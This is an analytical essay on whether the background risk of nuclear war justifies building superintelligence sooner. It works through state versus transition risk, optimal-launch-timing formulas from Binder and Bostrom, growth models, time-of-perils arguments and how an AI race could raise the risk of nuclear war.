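# Nuclear war risk in arguments about when to build advanced AI

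## What background, state and transition risks are

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, and those who expect it disagree about how soon anyone should build it. Waiting may make it safer, since researchers would have more time to learn how to control it. But every year that nuclear arsenals exist carries some chance of nuclear war, and a safe superintelligence might end that danger, so waiting could also prolong it. Some people conclude that waiting is itself reckless. Others reply that the nuclear danger is much smaller than the danger of building superintelligence too early, or that nobody can measure both on the same scale.

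Background risk is the risk humanity runs each year from everything except the creation of superintelligence: nuclear war, pandemics, asteroids and the rest. What counts as background depends on which danger is under study. The philosopher David Thorstad uses the term for all non-biological risks, according to an EA Forum *Summary* of his paper *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, because the calculation he criticises there is about biological ones. (The EA Forum is a discussion site of the effective altruism movement.)

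### How annual probabilities accumulate

The annual probability of an event is the chance that it happens within a given year. Suppose, for illustration, that nuclear war has an annual probability of 1%. The chance of avoiding war is then 0.99 over one year, 0.99 × 0.99 over two years, and so on. The chance of at least one war is therefore 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, over ten years, and 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, over a hundred. War becomes more likely than not after about 69 years. Adding the annual probabilities would give 10% for a decade, which is nearly right, and 100% for a century, which is far too high because some centuries would contain two or three wars and others none.

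In continuous time, the annual probability becomes a hazard rate, usually written λ, and the chance that nothing has happened by time *t* is exp(−λ*t*). At rates this low, the annual and continuous versions give almost the same numbers.

All this assumes that the rate is constant and known, but for nuclear war it is neither. The forum post *Existential risk modelling with continuous time Markov* uses a Markov model, which describes a world that jumps between a set of conditions, each jump having its own probability. Comments on the post suggest treating an ongoing war between great powers as a separate condition, with higher rates for many other disasters. They also warn that anyone who ignores their uncertainty about the rate will overestimate how fast the risk compounds.

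An example shows the size of that error. Suppose the true annual probability is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, so that the average is still 1%. Over ten years the chance of a war is 9.2%, instead of the 9.6% given by the simple formula, which hardly matters. Over a hundred years it is 47% instead of 63%. A century without war is likely at the lower rate, and seeing one would raise the probability that the lower rate is the true one from 50% to 86%. The simple formula therefore works well enough for a delay of a few years, but much less well for claims about the distant future.

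### Nuclear war and existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which describes an outcome that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) sorts such outcomes into extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, and an inescapable dystopia.

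Most nuclear wars would not be existential catastrophes. Bostrom calls a global disaster endurable if humanity could eventually recover from it and terminal if it could not. He counts even a world war with conventional weapons as endurable, though he adds that endurable does not mean acceptable. By his definition, a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not be an existential catastrophe, though it would be terrible for the cities hit. He is less sure about an all-out war between the United States and Russia, because the climatic effects are poorly known and survivors of a collapse might live under stone-age conditions in which the species could still die out. That uncertainty is enough for him to call such a war an existential risk, which is a much weaker claim than saying it would be an existential catastrophe.

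The forum user Jhrosenberg quotes a definition of unrecoverable collapse that requires either a world economy below $1 trillion a year or a population below one million, continuously for at least a million years. A war that killed half of humanity would leave about four billion people alive. It would meet this definition only if something kept their descendants below one of those thresholds for longer than *Homo sapiens* has existed.

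The probability of nuclear war therefore has to be kept separate from the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by nuclear war. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* (Anders Sandberg, 2017) gives a formula that relates the two. If disasters happen at rate λ, and each has a chance *p* of ending the species, then the chance of surviving to time *t* is exp(−*p*λ*t*). If, for illustration, the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year and one such war in a hundred would be an existential catastrophe, then the annual probability of existential catastrophe from nuclear war is one in ten thousand, or about 0.1% over a decade and 1% over a century. On these assumptions, using the 63% chance of war over a century as the risk to human survival would overstate that risk more than sixtyfold.

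However, the formula assumes that a disaster has no lasting effect if humanity survives it. Sandberg notes that a population still recovering from one disaster is vulnerable to smaller ones, which in his model pushes the long-run rate up slightly. A war can also be what Ord calls a risk factor, something that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe without being one itself. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord gave war between great powers as his example and guessed that ruling it out would remove perhaps a tenth of the existential risk of the coming century. His guess covers great-power war in general and the friction around it, not just nuclear war. Because of these lasting effects, *p* should include what happens in the damaged world afterwards.

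### State risks and transition risks

Nuclear danger builds up year by year, but the danger from superintelligence seems to follow a different pattern. The usual terms for this difference come from chapter 14 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), although the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* points out that the idea appeared slightly earlier.

In Bostrom's account, a state risk comes from being in a certain condition, and the total risk depends directly on how long that condition lasts. He gives the example of a soldier who is more likely to be hit by a sniper the longer he keeps his head above the parapet. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are state risks for humanity. War is also a state risk in a world of sovereign states with no authority above them, because the cumulative chance of a thermonuclear war grows for as long as that arrangement lasts.

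A step risk comes from making a necessary or desirable change, and it ends once the change is complete. Bostrom's example is crossing a minefield. Running across at twice the speed does not halve the danger, because the runner still has to step on the same ground. Bostrom thinks superintelligence may be like this if it arrives quickly, in which case the danger would depend on how well people had prepared, and hardly at all on whether the final leap took twenty milliseconds or twenty hours. Ord adopts the distinction in chapter 7 of *The Precipice* but uses the term "transition risk", which is now more common.

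A state risk gives a clear reason to hurry to leave the dangerous condition or make it less dangerous. A transition risk creates no general presumption for or against speed, according to the EA Forum entry, and the right pace depends on the particular case. Fitch summed up the distinction to Ord as meeting state risks as fast as possible and managing transition risks as sustainably as possible. In the book, Ord advises handling a transition with care rather than rushing it or merely postponing it.

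Sandberg shows the same thing on a graph of humanity's chance of having survived against time, with the chance on a logarithmic scale. A constant state risk appears as a straight line sloping down, and a transition risk appears as a sudden vertical drop. The timing of the drop doesn't affect the chance of surviving to a given later date, provided that the drop stays the same size and the slope is the same after it as before. If the transition also flattens the slope, sooner is better, unless going sooner makes the drop deeper. If it doesn't flatten the slope, there is a case for putting the transition off forever. Much of the argument about nuclear war and AI is about which of these descriptions fits. The rule for how much deeper a drop is worth accepting for an earlier flattening of the slope has to be derived separately.

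In 2014, Bostrom imagined a lever that speeds up or slows down the large-scale development of civilization, and asked which way to pull it. State risks are a reason to speed up if there is a realistic prospect of reaching a much safer era. But he judged the existential state risk at the time to be low, so a decade's delay would add very little of it, while ten more years of preparation might reduce the later transition risks a good deal. He gave no estimate to support this judgement, and it holds only if technology and politics are about as dangerous as they were then. His more durable point is that changing the speed of everything equally makes no difference to the outcome. If everything went twice as fast, including safety research and international crises, the same history would take half the time. Waiting therefore helps only if preparation gets ahead of what people are preparing for.

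Besides state risk, another proposed reason to hurry is that distant galaxies are receding beyond reach, so each year of waiting shrinks what humanity can ever settle. Ord estimates this loss at about one part in five billion a year and doesn't think it justifies rushing. The illustrative one-in-ten-thousand risk from nuclear war is half a million times larger. Any strong case for hurrying for the sake of humanity's whole future therefore has to rest on background risk.

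### Counting by the century or by the transition

Writers on existential risk often give a figure per century. Ord estimates the total risk this century at about one in six, most of it from AI. If the risk stayed at one in six every century, the chance of surviving ten centuries would be 16%. Whether that extrapolation makes sense depends on how much of the risk is transition risk, which two participants argued about in the comments under the *Summary* of Thorstad's paper.

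One commenter compared humanity to a person on a boat, who might fall in and drown at any time (a state risk) or while putting up the sail (a transition risk). Suppose that raising the sail carries a 50% chance of drowning, that there is no other danger, and that nobody knows when the attempt will come. To estimate the timing, the commenter used Laplace's law of succession, a rule that estimates the chance of an event only from how often it has happened so far. After one century without an attempt, the rule gives a one-in-three chance of an attempt in the next century, and so a one-in-six risk of drowning. The risk of drowning in the hundredth century from now is about 0.01%.

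The first-century risk in this example is the same one in six, but the chance of surviving ten centuries is 58%, and it never drops below 50%. The danger also doesn't visibly end in any particular century. A table of risks per century would show a slow, smooth decline and hide the key fact that the sail has to go up only once.

The other participant thought the metaphor was more confusing than helpful. Society is always in transition, so calling something a transition does not show that risk will fall afterwards. Anyone who believes it will fall should argue for that directly, and a gradual decline in state risk would have the same effect on humanity's prospects. The defender of the sail metaphor conceded most of this, saying it was meant only as a more natural way to count risk when one has a better idea of how risky a change is than of when it will come, and not as evidence that the danger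 ends.

That seems right, and decisions about timing give another reason to count this way. Delaying superintelligence changes the date of the transition, and a figure per century mixes the size of the risk with a forecast of that date. Nuclear risk is naturally stated per year, and superintelligence risk per transition, given a certain level of preparation. Whether the world would be safe afterwards (the "time of perils" hypothesis) is a separate question, but an important one. Thorstad calculates that for humanity to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting another billion years, the average risk per century has to be around one in a million.

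### Cases that fit badly

The invention of nuclear weapons brought both a transition risk and a state risk. Before the first atomic test in 1945, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk because people have to act on the probabilities they have at the time. That transition risk was over within moments. The state risk arose when two countries built arsenals large enough to wreck civilization, and it has lasted as long as the arsenals. The critic of the sail metaphor argued that nuclear weapons are now a permanent risk that rises and falls with geopolitics, and that future technologies could easily turn out the same way. The defender agreed about nuclear weapons but held that most AI risk is different.

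A third commenter replied that nuclear risk also looks like a transition over a long enough period, because the area that the world's arsenals could destroy has shrunk since its peak. But a state risk can fall and still be a state risk. Arsenals that have shrunk can grow again, and Bostrom noted in 2002 that the world's plutonium stock was about ten times the amount then in warheads. In deciding whether to delay superintelligence by five years, nuclear war is a state risk at whatever rate applies during those years.

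The EA Forum entry reasons that most existential risk must come from transitions, because natural risks are mostly state risks, man-made risks are mostly transition risks, and man-made risks are much larger. Nuclear weapons weaken this argument because they are a man-made state risk. The conclusion may still be true, but it has to be supported by estimates for AI in particular, not by the general category of man-made risks.

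Arms races have features of both state and transition risks. The danger accumulates for as long as the race lasts, as in a state risk. But a race also leads to an outcome, such as a settlement, a victory or a war, and its pace affects how dangerous it is. Bostrom describes two ways in which races go wrong: each side has an overriding incentive to keep building, and in a crisis each has an overriding incentive to strike first. A race run twice as fast lasts half as long, so if the danger per year doubles, the total stays the same, as in the minefield example. If the danger per year more than doubles, because warning systems are untested and nobody has had time to negotiate, the slower race is safer despite lasting longer. Which case holds depends on how the danger per year changes with the pace, and this can't be told from the labels "state" and "transition".

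The same goes for superintelligence if it arrives gradually. Bostrom called it a step risk only if the last stage is fast. Suppose instead that for fifteen years AI systems are capable enough to cause a catastrophe but not yet capable or trusted enough to prevent a nuclear war. Those years would be a state with its own hazard rate, and the risk of nuclear war would continue throughout. Moving through them quickly would shorten the exposure to both risks, but it would also leave people less time to notice and correct mistakes.

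Superintelligence might also leave a lasting hazard behind, as nuclear weapons did. Bostrom expects it to remove the risk of war, and his expectation applies at least where a single authority ends up in control. If several rival powers each had their own superintelligence, the world could survive the transition and still face a risk of war among them every year. The critic in the forum exchange asked why society should not settle at a risk of about 1%, neither negligible nor ruinous. If that means 1% a century, humanity would last another ten thousand years on average, which is long by historical standards but very short compared with the futures that make extinction seem so bad. A lasting hazard would also weaken the case for speed. If it were as large as the nuclear risk it replaced, people who hurried would have taken on the risk of the transition without becoming any safer from year to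 year.

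## When waiting lowers total risk

Whether a delay makes humanity safer depends on how fast it reduces the risk from superintelligence and how fast other risks build up in the meantime. D. Binder built a simple model of this trade-off in 2021. In the model, as described in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard.

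### Deriving the rule

For things to go well, humanity has to survive until superintelligence is launched, and then the launch has to be safe. Let S(t) be the chance of surviving until time *t* without superintelligence, and p(t) the chance that a system launched at *t* is safe. The chance of both is S(t)p(t), and the best launch date maximizes this product.

Background risk removes a fraction λ of the remaining chance of survival each year, so the rate of change of S is S′ = −λS. The product therefore changes at the rate

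S′p + Sp′ = S(p′ − λp).

Since S is positive, waiting helps as long as p′/p is greater than λ. Another year of waiting is worthwhile if the proportional increase in the chance of a safe launch is greater than the chance of some other existential catastrophe during that year. The increase is proportional because a background catastrophe only makes the outcome worse in futures that would otherwise have gone well. If a launch has a 50% chance of being safe, half of the futures that nuclear war destroys would have ended badly anyway.

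Now write *r* for the AI risk, 1 − p, and suppose that it falls at a constant proportional rate *k*. Then p′ = kr, and waiting helps while kr > λ(1 − r). Rearranging gives a threshold:

r* = λ/(λ + k).

Humanity should wait while the AI risk is above r* and launch once it has fallen to r*. In Binder's example, λ is 0.1% a year and AI risk falls by 10% a year, so r* is 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. If the risk starts at 20%, it takes ln(0.2/0.0099)/0.1, or about 30 years, to fall to r*. The table shows the results for other waiting times.

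| Wait | AI risk at launch | Background risk before launch | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0% | 80.0% |
| 10 years | 7.4% | 1.0% | 91.7% |
| 20 years | 2.7% | 2.0% | 95.4% |
| 30 years | 1.0% | 3.0% | 96.1% |
| 50 years | 0.1% | 4.9% | 95.0% |
| 100 years | 0.001% | 9.5% | 90.5% |

Most of the benefit of waiting comes in the first decade or two. Any wait between 20 and 50 years gives a result within about one percentage point of the best. Even waiting a century, much longer than this rule recommends, is better than launching immediately.

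If AI risk is 20%, launching immediately is right only if λ is at least 2.5% a year. That is 250 times the illustrative annual risk of existential catastrophe from nuclear war, which is one in ten thousand. Using that smaller figure for λ gives a best wait of 53 years. Using the 1% annual chance of nuclear war itself gives 8 years, but this treats every nuclear war as an existential catastrophe.

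The speed of safety research matters just as much. With λ back at 0.1%, the best wait is 9 years if AI risk falls by 50% a year and 79 years if it falls by 1% a year. If it falls by less than about 0.4% a year, launching immediately is best, because research is then too slow to offset even a small background risk.

### What the model assumes

The threshold formula needs several assumptions:

- The background rate is known and constant, and nobody can lower it except by launching a superintelligence.
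- A single decision-maker can launch at any time.
- A safe launch ends all other existential risk, and an unsafe one causes extinction.
- AI risk falls steadily as time passes, whatever else is going on in the world.
- All safe launches are equally good, nothing that happens before the launch counts, and no outcome is worse than extinction.

The first assumption, that background risk never falls below some fixed level, has the odd implication that humanity should launch the AI system at some point however dangerous it is, because otherwise humanity eventually dies out. This no longer follows if the risk could be lowered in another way, such as disarmament. The argument depends even more on the third assumption, that superintelligence would remove the background risk, and that assumption needs its own defence.

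Steady safety progress is also doubtful. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, summarised a 2023 debate about pausing AI, including the worry that hardware would keep improving during a pause. Developers could then make a sudden leap when it ended, and a leap is harder to test and correct than gradual progress. In that case, a year of waiting might add little to p, or even reduce it. Progress might also stall and then pick up. The rule compares rates at a single moment, so following it can mean launching during a lull when a longer wait would have been better.

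Binder relaxes the assumption of a single decision-maker. A government cares more about its own survival than about humanity's, so one that fears nuclear attack has a higher λ. If it puts the chance of its own destruction at 1% a year, and AI risk is falling by 10% a year, it would launch once AI risk fell to 9%, although humanity would do better to wait until 1%. A new safety technique that cut AI risk from 12% to 6% could then backfire, because the government would stop waiting and launch, exposing everyone to a 6% risk that more waiting could have reduced. Nuclear danger can therefore raise existential risk by making frightened governments hurry, even if many people would survive a nuclear war.

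### Nuclear war and other reasons to hurry

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, estimated both sides of the trade-off. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that solving the alignment problem (making an AI pursue the goals people intend) would take about 50 years. If the risk falls linearly over that time, each year of delay removes about one percentage point of AI risk. He compared this with the state risks in Ord's *The Precipice*, which add up to about 0.003% a year. Nuclear war accounts for about a third of that, at one in a thousand per century.

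The gain from a year's delay is therefore about 300 times the added state risk, and about 1,000 times the part due to nuclear war. If anything, this understates the case for waiting, because AI would have destroyed half of the futures lost to state risks anyway. McAleese admits that his guesses are very rough, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds to reverse the result. They are also dated, since his example of a recent AI system was GPT-3. A forecast of 50 years of steady research is of little use to someone who expects superintelligence much sooner.

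He found a better reason for haste in other dangerous technologies, such as synthetic biology and nanotechnology. He combined Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and for other man-made dangers and got a risk of about 8% this century, close to Ord's 10% for AI. Spread evenly over the century, that is a little under 0.1% a year, or about eighty times the figure for nuclear war. So Binder's example value for λ is reasonable for someone who accepts Ord's estimates, but hardly any of it comes from nuclear weapons.

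The difference is partly due to access, since only a few states have nuclear weapons, whereas synthetic biology might one day let almost anyone cause a catastrophe. McAleese also treats these technologies as transition risks, so the order in which they arrive matters. A safe superintelligence that came first could help humanity through the later transitions, but if it came last, humanity would have to go through the others without its help and then face the AI risk as well.

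McAleese objects that building AI first leaves less time for alignment research, which could cancel the benefit or raise the total risk. As an invented example, suppose the other technologies carry an 8% risk, and AI risk would fall from 50% to 30% while humanity dealt with them. Building AI first then gives a 50% chance of success, and building it last gives 0.92 × 0.70, or 64%. But if AI risk would fall only from 10% to 5%, building AI first is slightly better, at 90% against 87%. The case for going first is therefore strongest when AI is already fairly safe. McAleese would rather slow the other technologies down while safety research continues, an approach known as differential technological development. This would give researchers more time without leaving humanity exposed, though he concedes that the necessary coordination may be hard to achieve.

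Alexander was much more pessimistic about a world without AI. In his 2023 post he estimated about a 20% chance that AI would destroy the world, and a more than 50% chance that, without AI, humanity would be dead or in severe decline within a century. He thought synthetic biology was the most likely cause, followed by a mixture of stagnation, authoritarianism and falling birth rates, and he did not list nuclear war.

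Alexander thinks short, well-designed pauses could make AI much safer while adding little to the other risk, which he expects to take a few generations to become acute. The model also supports waiting. A 50% risk over a century is about 0.7% a year at a constant rate. Even if all of that were existential risk, which it isn't, an AI risk that started at 20% and fell by 10% a year would justify waiting about eleven years. Comparing 20% with 50% is relevant to whether humanity should ever build superintelligence, but it doesn't show that humanity should hurry, because the best date depends on how much each risk changes in the next year.

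### Short waits and long delays

The argument from background risk is much weaker against short delays than long ones, because exposure to that risk grows with the length of the delay. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Anthropic itself adopted a wait of only 14 days, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

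If waiting carries an existential risk of 0.1% a year, Binder's value for λ, then delaying superintelligence by 60 days adds about 0.016% of risk, 90 days adds about 0.025%, and 30 years adds 3%. If AI risk is 20%, a 90-day delay lowers total risk if it brings AI risk below about 19.98%. Safety progress that cuts AI risk by 10% a year would bring it down to 19.5% in that time. Ord's estimate for nuclear war alone puts the risk added by a 90-day delay at about one in 400,000.

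The wait would apply to each new AI model that is much more capable than the last, so the total delay could be longer than a single wait. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a model of how AI speeds up its own development and found that 60-day waits would delay superintelligence by about four months in total, because research would continue with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. At 0.1% a year, the risk of nuclear war over those four months is about 0.035%.

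Critics of the proposal mostly want more delay. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that delaying each of six generations of models by 14 days would add up to less than three months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk from AI very small would take many years of slowdown. If background risk is 0.1% a year, each decade of slowdown would add about one percentage point, which is no longer negligible but is still small if AI risk starts at 20%. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, opposes stopping or pausing AI altogether, but for different reasons. He calls it infeasible and undesirable because, in his view, authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and it can be built safely.

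### Counting only people alive today

The calculations so far use the impersonal view, which counts all the lives that may ever exist, so humanity's survival matters most. Bostrom's 2026 paper uses the person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who already exist. The choice of view greatly changes how much harm waiting does. Deaths from old age barely affect humanity's survival, because new generations replace the old, but old age is the main danger to people alive today.

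Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. With safe superintelligence, medicine would keep everyone's death rate at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means *x* must be below 97%. This high threshold depends on a cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%.

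The paper then lets the launch date vary. Let m₀ be the annual death rate before the launch and m₁ the rate after a safe one. Maximising expected years of life gives a threshold of

r* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k).

This is Binder's formula with the ordinary death rate in place of λ, apart from a small correction because people would still sometimes die after the launch. An average of 40 remaining years corresponds to an m₀ of 2.5% a year, which is 25 times Binder's λ. The threshold rises from about 1% to about 19%. For an AI risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best wait of eight months, compared with 30 years in Binder's example. If the risk starts at 50%, the best wait is just over nine years.

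Nuclear war has little effect on this result. If there is a 1% chance each year of a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity, an average person's chance of dying in one is 0.1% a year, compared with 2.5% from everything else. Adding that 0.1% to m₀ brings the best launch date forward by less than four months, even if superintelligence would eliminate the risk of nuclear war.

Bostrom also considers what would happen if the death rate doubled to 5% just as superintelligence became possible, for instance because the stakes had set off a major war. He uses a more detailed model here, in which safety research goes fastest just after developers first have a working system to study. In one scenario with a 20% initial risk, doubling the death rate cuts the best pause from 1.3 years to about seven months. With a 50% initial risk, it makes no difference. Bostrom calls the effect "fairly modest",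 though a greater rise in danger would have a greater effect. For nuclear war alone to double the death rate, a war that kills a tenth of humanity would need to have a 25% chance of happening each year.

The 2.5% annual death rate used in these results is too high for a short delay. It spreads people's deaths evenly over the years they have left, but most people alive today are young enough that few of them will die in the next year or two. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. At that rate, the best wait when starting from a 20% risk is about eleven years instead of eight months. The true answer is somewhat shorter, because today's population will die faster as it ages. Even at the lower rate, ordinary deaths would outnumber expected deaths from nuclear war by more than seven to one.

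The best wait also depends on how people value the future. If they value each later year of life 3% less than the year before, the best wait in the 20% example rises from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after a safe launch would also be twice as good, the wait drops to zero. Bostrom's overall advice is to move quickly until superintelligence is possible and then be ready to pause briefly before using it widely, when each month of safety work would achieve the most.

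The main criticism of this approach is that it gives no weight to people not yet born. A 97% risk of extinction can look acceptable only if the end of humanity is no worse than the deaths of everyone alive at the time. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, but unlike a failed operation, a failed launch might leave nobody alive.

Bostrom replies that the person-affecting view is only one of several ways to look at the question, and that his models don't support any particular policy by themselves. He accepts that existential risk becomes the central concern on the impersonal view. He also cites his 2003 paper, which showed that even very long delays can be best on that view if they make an existential catastrophe less likely. He had planned to include an impersonal analysis in the new paper but left it for future work, which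 he says "might never get done".

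## Whether building AI sooner would reduce nuclear danger

The case for building AI sooner depends on two assumptions in Binder's rule. The first is that a safe superintelligence would end the risk of nuclear war. The second is that the risk stays the same until then, however people build the system.

### Spending less time at each level of technology

An argument from economics supports speed in general. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start from a model in which the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. Write A for the level of technology and δ(A) for the hazard rate at that level. The total risk that humanity builds up is then

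∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA.

The right-hand side adds up the risk by level of technology instead of by date. Each level contributes its hazard rate multiplied by the time the world spends there, so moving through a level twice as fast halves its contribution. Suppose the world has to pass through a period with a 1% annual chance of nuclear war. The chance of a war during that period is 9.6% if it lasts ten years and 4.9% if it lasts five.

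In this model, halting technological progress is the worst policy, because any constant annual risk above zero eventually produces a catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The annual risk may have been much lower then, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and repeating the past century enough times would presumably end in disaster.

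The benefit of speed can be small. One simulation starts in 1949 and assumes that the risk of catastrophe from all man-made causes is now 0.1% a year. The annual risk rises until the late 2040s and then falls, and humanity's chance of surviving in the long run is about 65%. Skipping the next ten years would raise that chance by only 0.7 percentage points, because it would remove only the risk from those years. If superintelligence made the skip possible but carried more than about a 1.1% risk of catastrophe itself, humanity would be more likely to survive without it.

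According to the paper, however, speed improves the chance of long-run survival only if the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero. If it doesn't, a catastrophe is certain at any speed, and faster progress may bring it forward by moving the world sooner to a more dangerous level of technology.

All the technologies and institutions that affect risk also have to speed up together. In one example, technology becomes more dangerous over time while separate safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, so the hazard rate is (1 + t)ᵏ/(1 + t)². If *k* is 0.5, the total risk is finite and humanity has a 14% chance of surviving forever. If faster technology raises *k* to 1.5 and the safety measures stay on schedule, that chance falls to zero. A race to superintelligence looks more like this example than balanced progress, because treaties and crisis hotlines probably won't improve as fast as AI.

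Finally, faster development could raise or lower transition risk. Suppose the danger per year is proportional to the speed of development raised to the power ζ. Doubling the speed then multiplies the total risk by 2^(ζ − 1). If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference. If ζ is 1.5, doubling the speed raises the total risk by 41%, and if ζ is 0.5, it lowers it by 29%. Good safety policy widens the range in which speed helps, but mainly where one precaution covers many experiments, as monitoring wastewater for new diseases does. The model therefore supports hurrying through a period of nuclear danger, but it gives no general reason to hurry the creation of superintelligence.

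### Whether the danger would end

David Thorstad mainly objects that people assume the time of perils without showing it. Those who think existential risk is high usually attribute it to powerful new technology. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that future technology will be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will keep rising. In an online comment, he adds that few quantities in nature grow for a while, then drop almost to nothing and stay there forever. Without a specific reason to expect existential risk to follow this pattern, he would put the probability below one in a million.

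One possible reason is that people give up more consumption for safety as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Risk then rises and later falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for the time of perils, but he found two faults in an earlier version that Aschenbrenner published alone in 2020. It treated consumption as the source of risk, whereas most of the feared risks come from technology. It also assumed that societies spend the right amount on safety, although each country would rather let others pay.

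Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model withstands the criticism. In it, the hazard rate rises directly with technology but still eventually falls if the value of extra consumption declines quickly enough. This answers Thorstad's point about technology but not the one about spending, and they accept that bad enough policy could reverse their result. The policy caveat matters a great deal for nuclear weapons, because rival governments control the arsenals and fear one another, and economic growth since 1949 has not led any of the great powers to disarm.

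Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, agree that hardly anyone has argued for the fall in risk, but offer a political reason to expect it. Several theories of international relations predict global institutions strong enough to settle disputes between great powers, and one theorist, Alexander Wendt, guesses that a world state will emerge within about 200 years. Thorstad doubts that unity would help enough, because some countries already contain more than 5% of the world's people, so a world government would have at most twenty times as many people to protect. But his calculation covers only how much a government would care about extinction, while Jebari and Adler's main point is that great powers would stop preparing to fight each other.

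If that is right, politics could end nuclear danger without AI, though slowly. At a 1% annual probability, the chance of at least one nuclear war in 200 years is 87%. If one such war in a hundred were an existential catastrophe, the risk to humanity's survival over that period would be 2%. Waiting for a political solution would then be fairly safe for the species, but any wars in the meantime would be terrible for the people who lived through them.

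The most explicit argument that AI could remove the danger of nuclear war starts from the slow progress towards ending war. Trade, education and democracy seemed to be making war between great powers obsolete until the mid-2010s, when Russia and China moved back towards one-man rule. Financial and ecological crises can also contribute to war, and a single failure to prevent it would be enough for catastrophe. On this argument, a superintelligence would have no national loyalty and could propose political solutions that people cannot find, so waiting to build it is reckless, and anyone who wants to ban it should propose another way to prevent nuclear war.

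Supporters of building AI sooner to reduce nuclear danger also point to the absence of visible alien civilizations. An AI that destroyed its makers would survive and could spread through the galaxy, whereas a nuclear war would leave nothing for us to see, so they infer that nuclear war is the more common fate. But we may see nothing because civilizations are rare. Even if humanity needs another way out of nuclear danger, it doesn't need to hurry, because it could take the same way out ten years later. On the illustrative figures, that delay would add about 0.1% of existential risk.

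Thorstad leaves AI out of his paper because, he says, it raises too many further questions. One is how superintelligence would remove the nuclear danger. It might help states reach and keep agreements. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions that advanced AI could monitor arms control treaties, help states make binding promises and reduce misjudgement in crises. Superintelligence might instead let one country dominate its rival by finding the rival's submarines and mobile missiles and shooting down any remaining missiles, so that the country could attack without fear of retaliation.

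Dominance by one state would undermine the deterrence that now keeps the peace. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) explains that nuclear states are secure because an attacker expects devastating retaliation. If retaliation remains possible after superintelligence, no state has won a decisive advantage, and some nuclear danger remains unless the rivals also reach an agreement. If one state's superintelligence would make retaliation impossible, its rivals have a reason to act before that state finishes building it. The years before superintelligence would therefore be more dangerous if it could end nuclear danger more completely by force.

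### How an AI race could lead to war

War harms both sides, so there is usually some bargain that both would prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon argued that rational states go to war when obstacles keep them from reaching such a bargain. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* applies his theory to a period in which AI automates research and technology changes very quickly.

One obstacle is that a country about to gain overwhelming power may struggle to make a credible promise not to abuse it, even if its rival would gladly make concessions in return. States keep promises partly because others can punish them later, and nobody could punish a country that had taken control of the world. The weaker side might therefore see immediate war as its best option.

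Private information about each side's strength could also lead to war. Inspectors can count missiles, but AI is much harder to measure, and Rendall and colleagues note that current tests of its abilities are imprecise. Cyberattacks might also have disabled one side's weapons without its knowledge. Both sides could therefore enter a war expecting to win.

Rapid change also makes mistakes more likely, because leaders would have less time to decide and no experience of similar crises. Some might hand launch decisions to AI. Several governments have given assurances that they would not, but the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating nuclear retaliation. A weaker state that feared a surprise attack might want something similar. Fearon expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. That would help only if leaders believed their forces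 were safe, because even a mistaken fear of a disarming strike can make them quick to launch.

Leaders have considered preventive attacks on rising rivals. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But the United States attacked neither country, so these cases are also evidence of restraint.

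In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) studied three scenarios involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. They concluded that preventive war is unlikely. They thought a country that already had AGI would be more likely to attack to keep its monopoly than a rival would be to prevent one. So the danger might continue after the first country builds AGI, when people who favor building AI sooner expect it to start falling.

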